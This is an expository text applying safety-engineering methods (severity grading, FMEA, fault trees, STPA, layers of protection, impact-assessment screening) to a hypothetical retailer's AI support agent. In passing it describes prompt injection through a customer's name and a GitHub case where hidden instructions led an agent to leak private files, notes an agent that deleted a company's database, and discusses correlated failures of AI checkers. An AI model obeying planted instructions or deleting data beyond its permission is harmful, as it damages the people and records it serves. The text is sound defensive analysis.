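- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest.

Together these give an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards below A are marked QM, for quality management, and need only the company's normal quality procedures.

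A study for NHTSA, the American road safety agency, shows how the process works for automatic lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. The analysts identified five hazards, including the system steering too much and taking the car out of its lane. They also listed 48 driving situations, such as travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway.

The scores here are illustrative. A crash at that speed could kill someone, so the severity is S3. People often drive on highways, so the exposure is E4. If the system can overpower the driver, the controllability is C3. These scores give ASIL D in the grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* The carmaker could limit the system's steering force so that the driver can override it. If most drivers could then recover, the controllability would be C2 and the level would fall to ASIL C. If almost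 any driver could, the controllability would be C1 and the level ASIL B.

NHTSA gives a limit of 3 newton-metres as an example and notes that the system may then be unable to follow sharper curves. A limit like this also depends on someone holding the wheel. The study therefore separately considers a driver who is supposed to supervise the car but isn't paying attention, because carmakers can foresee this. After considering every situation, the assessor gives the hazard the worst level found.

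The grid is equivalent to adding the scores. Apart from scores of zero, which remove a hazard from the process, a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Krisper's objection to arithmetic with rankings applies here too, since there is no obvious reason why one step of exposure should offset exactly one step of severity. As NHTSA acknowledges, a hazard with the highest severity can end up at A or QM. Such a low rating would be a poor result for Action C, because the agent's exposure would be low, as it cleans the database only once a month, but one bad run is enough to delete 40,000 records.

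Aviation's DO-178C grades software by severity alone, while the process industries use the safety integrity levels of IEC 61511, which specify how much a protective function must reduce risk.

### The argument for reviewing by consequence

Some proposals for AI agents resemble the military method. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent's impact from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one that makes recommendations to an important decision-maker scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. A second score, from 1 to 5, measures autonomy. The presence of a human affects both scores, so the method partly counts it twice.

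The argument behind such methods has three premises:

1. Nobody can estimate an agent's probability of failure well.
2. A reviewer can bound the agent's worst credible consequence from its permissions.
3. When the likelihood is unknown and the consequence is bounded, the depth of review should follow the consequence.

### Estimating how often an agent fails

The first premise is too strong for actions that an agent performs often. If staff checked 1,500 refunds at the retailer's error rate of 1 in 50, they would find about 30 mistakes, which is enough to estimate the rate fairly well.

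Rare actions are different. Suppose an action succeeds in all of n independent trials. The highest failure probability p that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the agent cleans the database once a month for five years without a bad deletion, those 60 successes show only that the probability of one is below about 1 in 20 per cleaning. To show that it is below 1 in 500, the retailer would need about 1,500 successes in a row, which would take 125 years.

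It could instead run 1,500 clean-ups on copies of the database in a few days. The results would be useful evidence, but the formula holds only if future runs resemble the tests. An attacker who hides instructions in a customer's name is looking for a case that the tests missed, and a new version of the model may fail in new ways. The premise is therefore easier to defend if it is limited to rare actions and untested conditions.

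The Department's software safety handbook puts the burden of proof on the developer. A presentation at the NDIA quotes its rule for fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller faults could combine to cause an accident. Engineers must set the probability of a software error to 1 unless analysis supports a lower number. The expected loss from an unanalysed function then equals the whole loss, unless something other than the software can prevent it. Because developers can justify a lower number with analysis, the rule doesn't depend on the probability being impossible to estimate.

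### Bounding the worst consequence

The second premise works well for narrow tools. If the payment system rejects any refund of $100 or more, a single refund can't cost the retailer $100, however badly the model behaves. *Recursive Governance* relies on the same idea when it counts an agent's registered tools by severity class, instead of counting the calls the agent makes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise uses separate scales for an agent's capability and the autonomy an organisation allows it. Capability informs the level of autonomy but doesn't determine it, so a company can give a very capable model very limited permissions.

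The worst consequence of a general tool is much harder to bound. A command line lets an agent run any program available to its account. The agent could then affect everything the account can reach, and anything else it could reach with passwords it finds or software it downloads. Describing the worst consequence as "all company data, and possibly other companies' computers" would be useless for comparing agents. The model's capabilities also matter again, because a weak model might never find a password that a strong one could find quickly.

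Email has a simpler interface but a similar problem, because a message can contain any text. If Action B offered each of the 40,000 customers a free $900 laptop, and the retailer had to honour the offer, this would cost the retailer $36 million.

Developers can often restore a bound by changing the tool. They can replace the command line with a few specific commands, or run it on an isolated copy of the system with no network connection and no live passwords. For large mailings, they can restrict the agent to fixed templates. If none of this is practical, the retailer should give the tool the top grade instead of inventing a figure.

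The word "credible" is another weakness in this premise. The previous section considered a customer whose violent former partner learns her address from the email and kills her. If this is credible, every email that could disclose an address is Catastrophic. If it isn't, somebody has judged it too unlikely to count, so the method still depends on likelihood. A yes-or-no judgement is easier than estimating a probability, but the people who want to use the agent have a reason to answer no. *Recursive Governance* partly remedies this by requiring the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign the impact score that the business owner assigns.

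### When every agent is in the top class

Grading by the worst case may fail to distinguish between agents. In the military table, software that acts without possible intervention gets index 1 whenever the severity is Critical or Catastrophic. Under the retailer's thresholds, any loss of $1,000 or more is that severe. Most useful agents have at least one permission that could cause such a loss, and if they all get index 1, the grade no longer helps reviewers decide where to spend their time.

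One reply is to grade each function separately, as the Department does. The $80 refund is then Negligible and gets index 4 even if the agent acts alone, while the deletion gets index 1. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) similarly bases its levels of autonomy on the criticality of individual acts. At level 3, a system carries out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision and refers cases outside its domain to people. At level 4, it may also carry out highly critical acts, but only within a bounded domain.

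Separate grades can be misleading when the same model performs both functions. An attacker could get the agent to delete records by hiding an instruction in a refund request. To justify the lower grade, the retailer would have to make sure that an agent handling refunds can't also use the deletion tool.

Developers can also lower the grade by changing the design. The Department, like ISO/IEC, ranks design changes above warnings and procedures, and it advises against relying only on procedures and training when a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical.

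A cap on deletions is one such change. Action C's repair bill of $30,000 for 40,000 records works out at 75 cents each. If the cost is proportional to the number of records, and the agent acts alone, daily caps would have these effects:

| Daily cap | Worst loss in a day | Severity | Index | Time to process 40,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 or more | Catastrophic | 1 | One run |
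| 1,000 records | $750 | Marginal | 3 | 40 days |
| 100 records | $75 | Negligible | 4 | 400 days |

The lower grades are justified only if someone would notice a bad deletion within a day. If nobody noticed for 40 days, the loss under the 1,000-record cap would be $30,000 again. A spending cap has the same weakness, since an agent can issue many small refunds. It also has a drawback similar to that of the steering limit in cars, because a customer who is owed $900 for a broken laptop has to wait for a person to approve the refund.

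The retailer could also have the agent clean a staging copy, so that the worst result of the agent's action is a ruined copy. Replacing the live database with the copy is then a separate action, with the same severity as cleaning the live database directly. A short program could make the replacement after checking, for example, that the copy still contains every customer with a recent order.

The program that enforces the cap or checks the copy still needs careful review, because the Department treats anything that mitigates a Catastrophic or Critical hazard as safety-critical itself. But engineers can analyse a short program much more thoroughly than they can a language model, so these designs are an improvement. They work only if the agent can't change the program.

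### The cost of checking and of waiting

The third premise also ignores what review costs. Suppose staff cost $30 an hour and catch half of the agent's mistakes. Checking a refund takes one minute and costs 50 cents, while checking the deletion takes two hours and costs $60. The expected savings are:

$$\text{refund: } 0.02 \times \$80 \times 0.5 = \$0.80, \qquad \text{deletion: } 0.002 \times \$30{,}000 \times 0.5 = \$30$$

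On these figures, the retailer should check every refund and let the deletion go ahead unchecked, which is the opposite of what it would do under review by consequence.

The result depends on the estimate that the deletion goes wrong 1 time in 500. The check pays for itself if the true figure is above 1 in 250, but five years without a failure would show only that it is below about 1 in 20. At 1 in 20, the check would save $750 on average. After accounting for the cost of the check, the retailer wastes an average of $30 by checking if the estimate is right, but loses an average of $690 by not checking if the true figure is 1 in 20. This is a good reason to base the depth of review on the consequence when the probability is this uncertain, but only if the review is cheap compared with the possible loss. A $2,000 check wouldn't be worthwhile even at 1 in 20.

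Waiting for approval can also cause harm. Suppose the agent can freeze a customer's account when a thief seems to be using it. At worst, a mistaken freeze stops the customer from placing an urgent order, but if the agent waits, the thief can keep spending. The Department's definition of a safety-critical function covers both cases, since it includes functions whose "failure to operate" would directly cause a serious mishap. An assessor can therefore grade the freeze by whichever is worse, the harm from freezing the account by mistake or the harm from failing to freeze it.

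A high grade wouldn't necessarily slow the agent down. Criticality determines how much evidence the retailer needs before it relies on a function, and the retailer can gather that evidence before switching the function on. It could test the freeze thoroughly, including on customers who are travelling or have just changed their address, and then let the agent freeze accounts without waiting for anyone.

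## Tracing an action to its consequences

A reviewer can only grade consequences that somebody has thought of. The $30,000 repair bill for Action C is based on one possible mistake, a bad rule for spotting duplicates, but the agent could make others. *Hazard analysis* is the search for ways a system could cause harm. Analysts can search forward, from a fault to its effects, or backward, from a harm to its possible causes.

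### Forward from a fault

The best-known forward method is *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA). The analyst lists the parts of a system, writes down how each part could fail, and works out the effect. Traditional versions also grade how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how easily someone would detect it. Part of a table for Action C might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | How staff would notice |
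|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | Treats two people with the same name and address as one | A real customer loses her record | She complains |
| Language model | Leaves out the condition at the end of the command | Every customer loses their record | Orders stop within minutes |
| Database connection | Drops out halfway through | Half the duplicates remain | An error message |
| Nightly backup | Hasn't run for a week | None, until someone needs the backup | They probably wouldn't |

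The last row looks harmless because the analyst considers one failure at a time, and a failed backup does no damage until the agent also deletes the wrong records.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI. It links each failure to typical causes, signals that would reveal it and controls that would limit it. The causes include some outside the model, such as changes in a tool's interface and unclear rules about whom to alert. It also notes that agents can add failures in planning and action.

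FMEA's grades can also help sort failures once an agent is running. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, using an early-stage system that processed synthetic audit documents, some with planted errors. Across 220 runs, fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 minor ones to automatic tracking, so people had to investigate only about 2% of the findings. But the monitors couldn't distinguish the documents with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the system's stages fitted together masked the difference, and the severity grades couldn't help with errors that the monitors had missed.

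An *event tree* is another forward method. The analyst starts with a single event and draws two branches at each safeguard, one where it works and one where it fails. Suppose the agent proposes to delete the records of real customers, and the retailer has a rule check, a human reviewer and a backup. The tree then has four endings: the rule check stops the deletion, the reviewer stops it, the staff restore the records from the backup, or the retailer loses the records for good.

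### Backward from a loss

A *fault tree* starts at the other end. The analyst writes the loss at the top and asks what would have to happen for it to occur, joining the causes with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. For Action C, part of the tree would be:

$$\text{permanent loss} = \text{wrong deletion} \;\text{AND}\; (\text{backup failed} \;\text{OR}\; \text{nobody noticed in time})$$

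The failed backup now appears next to the wrong deletion, so the analyst can't dismiss it. The method's weakness is that it only covers losses that someone has written at the top. An analyst who starts with lost order histories might never discover that the deleted records also held customers' requests not to receive marketing emails. Someone working forward through the contents of the records would be more likely to find this.

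FMEA, event trees and fault trees work best when accidents start with something failing. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, argue that many accidents in software-heavy systems happen while every part is working as designed. In one of their examples, a Navy pilot followed the plan by aiming at the aircraft ahead and trying to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software switched to a missile in a better position, as designed, and fired it, but that missile was live.

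Agents seem prone to this kind of problem because they combine tools that nobody designed to work together. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 software repositories and found that failures rarely stayed within a single component. FMEA still has some use, since many of the faults presumably began in one component before spreading, but an analyst who examined only that component would miss much of the effect.

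### STPA and its first two steps

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding unsafe interactions as well as failures. It models a system as a set of *controllers*, which may be people, programs or AI agents. Each controller gives commands, called *control actions*, to something else and receives information back. An agent's tool calls fit this description well, so an STPA analyst examines much the same unit as a reviewer of single actions.

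Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps. (*RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for systems that learn by trial and error, counts the writing of safety requirements as a fifth.)

The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. Stakeholders list the losses they won't accept, which can include leaked information or lost reputation as well as injury. This suits agents better than the narrower definitions of harm in the military standard and Guide 51. The analyst then lists the hazards, including states that would lead to a loss only in the worst circumstances. Two hazards for the retailer are:

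- H-1: The database has no complete record of a real customer.
- H-2: The database holds conflicting records of one customer.

H-1 might do no harm if the customer never shops there again, but it is still a hazard because she might return. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards and advise against naming a component in any of them. "The matching rule fails" would be a poor hazard because it would lead the analyst to overlook other ways to lose a customer's record. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, so H-1 becomes "the database must have a complete record of every real customer".

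The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. At the retailer, a support manager instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, the database returns the number of records deleted, and the agent reports to the manager. Even this small diagram shows a problem, which is that the manager learns about the deletion only from the agent that carried it out.

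### Four kinds of unsafe control action

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here for Action C:

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't delete a duplicate when it contains the customer's old address | H-2 |
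| Given when harmful | The agent deletes a record when it belongs to a different person with the same name and address | H-1 |
| Wrongly timed or ordered | The agent deletes a duplicate before copying its order history to the remaining record | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | The agent stops when it has removed the duplicate from the accounts table but not from the delivery table | H-2 |
| Continued too long | The agent keeps deleting after staff have reported a mistake | H-1 |

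The last two rows together make up the fourth kind.

A reviewer of tool calls can easily overlook the first row, because the agent makes no call to review. Suppose a parcel goes to the customer's old address because of the duplicate record, with an invoice that shows her new address. If she moved to escape a violent partner, leaving the duplicate in place could be more dangerous for her than deleting the wrong record.

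The second row covers several mistakes. For a command with adjustable settings, Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to consider too much, too little and the wrong direction. If the command left out the condition that limits the deletion, it would delete too much. If it kept the older record and deleted the newer one, that would arguably be the wrong direction.

The fourth kind applies only to actions that last for some time. Deleting the 40,000 records can be stopped halfway if the agent works in 40 batches, but not if the database deletes them all in a single step. The analyst could also treat "start deleting" and "stop deleting" as separate commands, and a late stop would then be a problem of timing. Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes to show that the analyst finds the same dangers either way.

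The second row describes a real situation, that the record belongs to someone else. It doesn't say "when the agent mistakes two people for one" because that is a cause, and the analyst looks for causes later. The analyst must also keep a row even if the retailer has a backup, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the backup fails.

Each row then becomes a constraint on the agent. For instance, the third row becomes "the agent must not delete a duplicate until the remaining record contains its order history". A short program can check this before each deletion.

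The fourth step is to find *loss scenarios*, which explain how the unsafe actions could happen. One common cause is an error in the *process model*, the controller's picture of what it controls. For example, the agent might see customers' names and addresses but not their dates of birth, and so mistake a father and son with the same name for one person. The agent's procedure might also be faulty, or an attacker might have hidden an instruction in a customer's name. The analyst also considers safe commands that go wrong after the agent issues them. The agent might list the right record numbers, for example, but another program might reassign those numbers before the deletion runs.

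This last step has the least structure, and newcomers may get stuck on it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios so that reviewers can find gaps. The work also grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

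### STPA on AI agents

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. They helped to create the method, so their judgement needs outside support. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) provides some by describing a pilot on ordinary software at Google. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been discovered earlier. Mylius also tried STPA on paper, for an imagined deployment of an advanced agent, and identified causes that an unstructured analysis might miss.

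In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use the method to derive enforceable rules from hazards. Their imagined agent resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, and although every tool works properly, the email reveals what the treatment is for.

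Doshi and colleagues start with the people involved, including coworkers who never use the agent, and turn what each person values into a possible loss, such as a leak for someone who values privacy or a late notice for someone who values timely communication. They then write rules precise enough for a program to enforce: the agent must not email anyone details that are private from them, and it must email every attendee after each change to an event. A program outside the agent would block some tool calls, require others, allow safe ones and ask the user about the rest. For this to work, they want every tool to have labels that state, for example, whether its data are confidential.

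Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in Alloy, a program that can check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings and notify people. This is strong evidence about the model in Alloy but much weaker evidence about a real agent. If somebody labels a private event as public, the rules will let it through. They had also not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on real tool calls.

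In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered a coding agent working inside an AI company. They set aside FMEA, event trees and fault trees because the dangers might come from interactions, or develop gradually with no obvious first event. They used STPA instead, and identified six losses and eight hazards. In one unsafe control action, the safety team orders an agent to stop only after it has produced something harmful. The cause might be a slow approval procedure or a warning stuck in a queue, neither of which involves a broken part.

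Carlucci and colleagues also examined the published safety policies of AI developers, using a related method for early designs. They found a named role with authority to expand a deployment but no named role with authority to reduce it. A developer might have someone who can reduce a deployment without saying so publicly.

These results all came from public documents about a generic company. Without operational data, Carlucci and colleagues could not confirm that the hazards occur, and they declined to rank them by severity and likelihood. They call their results candidates because they used a language model to suggest loss scenarios and a second instance to group them. The late stop could be confirmed by timing how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it.

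Language models are attractive for this work because the tables are so long. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions. But a tool that helps with safety analysis can itself be unsafe. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied the four kinds of unsafe control action to one such tool and found, among other hazards, that it might email a report before errors were resolved, and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

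### Bow-ties and layers of protection

Once analysts have found a dangerous event, they need to know whether the safeguards around it are enough. A *bow-tie diagram* shows this on one page. The event goes in the middle, and lines fan out from it to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards are marked on the lines, where those on the left prevent the event and those on the right limit the damage.

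For Action C, the event in the middle might be "the live database loses real customers". The bad matching rule, the hidden instruction and the missing condition would be on the left. The rule check and the reviewer would sit on all three lines from these causes to the event, so if the reviewer were on holiday, every line would be weaker. The backup would be on the right, perhaps with a message inviting customers to report anything missing. A bow-tie makes it obvious when a company has only prevention measures and no way to recover.

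*Layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) adds numbers. According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, people at a 1997 conference on risk analysis agreed that the method needed a book, which came out in 2001. An analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies by the chance that each layer of protection fails when needed:

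$$f_{\text{loss}} = f_{\text{cause}} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 10 wrong deletions a year. The rule check misses 1 in 10 of them, the reviewer misses 1 in 5, and the backup fails 1 time in 20. The retailer would then expect

$$10 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

permanent losses a year, or one in a century. AIChE's *LOPA*, a short introduction to the method, describes such inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates, so 0.01 should be taken as a rough figure. The company compares it with its own limit for tolerable risk. The sum covers only one cause, so the retailer would need another calculation for hidden instructions, against which the rule check might be useless.

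### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the rule check compares names and addresses, and the reviewer sees only names and addresses. A father and son with the same name at the same address would get past both. If the reviewer always misses what the rule check misses, the reviewer adds nothing, and the result is

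$$10 \times 0.1 \times 1 \times 0.05 = 0.05$$

losses a year, or one every 20 years. The reviewer still misses only 1 in 5 of all wrong deletions. But most of the ones the reviewer would catch never get that far, because the rule check has already stopped them. The retailer should therefore test the reviewer on mistakes that the rule check let through.

The backup may not be independent either. If each night's copy replaces the last, the backup helps only when someone notices the mistake within a day, and mistakes that have passed two checks are likely to be hard to notice.

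The usual test, according to the engineering consultancy Primatech, is that a layer counts as independent only if its effectiveness doesn't depend on the original event, on any part of another counted layer, or on the conditions that made another layer fail. If two layers can fail from the same cause, the analyst counts only one. Counting the rule check but not the reviewer gives 0.05 again.

That rule can be too strict. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* uses a gas pipeline example to argue that ignoring a partly dependent layer is too pessimistic and treating it as independent is too optimistic. It proposes combining an event tree for the accident with fault trees for the layers, so that a shared cause appears explicitly in the calculation.

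Shared causes are a particular concern when the safeguards are language models. If the retailer used the same model to propose deletions and to check them, the checker could easily mistake two customers for one for the same reason the proposer did. Buying the checker from another company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

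Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in models acting as judges, which had to pick the better of two responses. They tested ten judges built from five small models and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They express the loss of information as an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

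Here n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation. Ten judges therefore provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The result was worse for three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

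The retailer's example shows how much this could matter. If two checks miss with probabilities p and q, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Suppose the retailer replaced both the rule check and the reviewer with language models that had the same miss rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Correlation | Chance that the second check misses what the first missed | Permanent losses a year |
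|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.010 |
| 0.21 | 45% | 0.023 |
| 0.56 | 87% | 0.044 |
| 0.67 (the highest possible here) | 100% | 0.050 |

If the two checks were as correlated as the three leading models, the second check would be nearly worthless. Hossain and colleagues studied judgements about text, so the correlation for database commands could be higher or lower. The retailer could measure it by planting known mistakes and recording which ones each check misses.

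Mixing different kinds of model seems to help. In the same study, the errors of leading models and small ones had a correlation of only 0.07. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of a different type of automated judge. One possible reason it gives is that both types read instructions too literally. A better approach is to give the checks different information, such as customers' purchase histories.

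Safeguards can also lose their independence over time. Carlucci and colleagues describe how pressure to work faster might lead a company to grant more exceptions to its permissions, remove alarms that never seem to go off, and give its reviewers more to check. Each change is reasonable alone, but they all weaken the safeguards. Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they receive the agent's explanation along with its work, because they may check whether the work matches the explanation without asking whether the explanation is right. The retailer could have its reviewer examine a pair of records before reading the agent's reasons for classifying them as duplicates.

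### Starting from capabilities

STPA takes time, and a company with dozens of agents may not be able to do it for each one. The Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which Khoo and colleagues published in December 2025, is a quicker alternative. (It shares the abbreviation ARC with the TrustX scheme.) A central team keeps one register of risks for the whole organisation, and developers look up those that apply to their agent.

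Each risk in the register combines three things:

- a source, which may be a component such as the model, a design choice such as the access controls, or a capability such as handling business transactions;
- a type of failure, in which the agent itself performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions;
- a harm from a list of nine categories, such as damage to data or harm to users.

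For the retailer's deletion, the source would be the capability to manage files and data, the failure would be the agent's own error, and the harm would be to data. For the hidden instruction, the source would be the same, but the failure would be manipulation by an outsider. Some combinations of source, failure and harm make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support.

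The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and drops those below the company's thresholds. In one worked example, 38 risks apply to an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Ten remain after scoring, and these lead to 17 controls. The coding agent that might delete database tables has more capabilities and a more cautious owner, so 48 risks apply and 25 remain. Deleting tables scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood because a similar tool, Replit, had already deleted a company's database.

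The framework takes little effort to use and gives developers something specific to do. Its main weakness is in the thresholds. The owner of the research agent keeps only risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 3 would be dropped. This lets likelihood override consequence, and likelihood is hardest to estimate for rare events. A company could fix this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5. Khoo and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the register contains the right risks and whether the controls reduce them.

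### Whether a list of actions can be complete

Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim is plausible because a command is either given or not, and a given command can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the analyst still has to think of the situations that belong under each kind, and cannot prove that they haven't missed one like the father and son with the same name.

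The proof also assumes that the analyst has listed every control action. That is possible for the retailer's agent, which has a fixed set of tools, but not for an agent with a command line, which can write new programs. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks for a similar reason. They think a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements.

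An agent with a fixed set of 12 tools can make almost 3 million different sequences of six calls, even ignoring what each call contains. Doshi and colleagues mention a real case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing changes are both normal tasks for a coding agent.

Companies can avoid part of the problem by listing what an agent may do and refusing everything else. An incomplete list causes inconvenience instead of harm, because the agent has to ask about anything missing from it. The list still needs rules about combinations of actions, such as one that nothing from a private file may go into a public message.

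Analysts can also estimate how many hazards they have missed. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same system. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 20 / 0.4 = 50 in total. The teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams relied on the same language model and therefore had 16 hazards in common, the estimate would drop to about 38. Having found 34, they would seem nearly finished, because they had missed the same hazards.

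STPA begins with losses, which is sensible because a list of losses is much shorter than a list of actions. But the list of losses contains only what the people consulted thought to mention. A retailer that asked only its own departments would probably hear about repair bills and lost sales, and might never hear about a customer whose invoice goes to her old address.

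## Impact assessments: who is affected and how much review follows

An impact assessment is meant to find that customer before the retailer decides anything. A thorough study can take months, so organisations first use *screening* to decide which proposals need one. They have to screen with little information, because the study that would supply it hasn't happened yet.

### Screening in American environmental law

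Screening grew out of the National Environmental Policy Act, which the US Congress passed in 1969. Under the Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects that they carry out, fund or permit. An agency puts each proposal on one of three tracks:

- A *categorical exclusion* covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as routine building maintenance. The agency does no further study unless there are extraordinary circumstances, for example a protected species living in the roof.
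- An *environmental assessment* is a short study of a proposal whose effects are probably not significant, or whose significance nobody knows. It ends with either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to do the full study.
- An *environmental impact statement* is the full study, for a proposal with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect. It also has to compare alternatives, including doing nothing.

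The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the process, has estimated that about 95% of reviews are exclusions and fewer than 1% are full statements. Such a system depends on good exclusions. It helps that an agency defines each category in advance, when it has no particular project to defend, and that it does a short study instead of granting an exemption when it is uncertain.

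Agencies can also avoid the full study by promising to take measures that would bring the effects below the threshold, such as building outside the nesting season. The finding of no significant impact then depends on the agency keeping its promise.

The three tracks still apply because Congress wrote them into the Act itself in 2023, even though the Council withdrew the regulations in 2025 that had guided all agencies since 1978. Many agencies published new procedures that summer. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far to study a project's effects. Screening now depends more on the judgement of the agency, which is often the body that wants the project to go ahead.

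### Canada's questionnaire

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* screens software in a similar way, but uses a score instead of the agency's judgement. Federal departments must complete this online questionnaire before they automate an *administrative decision*, an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

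| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | 87% |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** | |

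The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the revised questions. The assessor rates impacts as reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and their duration from brief to perpetual. Separate questions cover rights, dignity and privacy, health, economic interests and the environment. Others ask whether some clients would suffer more than others, and what could happen to people the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

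The tool adds up the risk points to give a raw score R and the mitigation points to give M. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a 15% deduction:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} R/169 & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85R/169 & \text{if } M \geq 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

A score of up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

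Suppose the retailer used the questionnaire to assess its support agent. The questionnaire applies only to the Canadian government, so this is an analogy, and the points are invented. Without a deletion tool, the agent scores 80 points, or 47%, which is Level II. Adding the tool adds 8 points for impact, which raises the score to 52% and moves the agent to Level III.

The retailer has 61 mitigation points, just below the 61.6 it needs. One more point would cut the raw score from 88 to 74.8, which is 44% of the maximum, and return the agent to Level II. That point could come from a measure unrelated to deletion, such as a better explanation of refused refunds. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, so it can't make a very risky system look harmless, but a small gain in mitigation points can still cause a large drop in the score at the threshold.

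A bigger weakness is that the impact area carries too few points. A system with all 52 impact points and no others would score 31% and be Level II. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but one with the worst possible impacts would still need roughly 35 points from the other areas to reach Level III. Some questions in those areas ask who developed the software or whether it uses data from several sources. These factors matter, but a system that can do irreversible harm is no safer for having been developed within one department.

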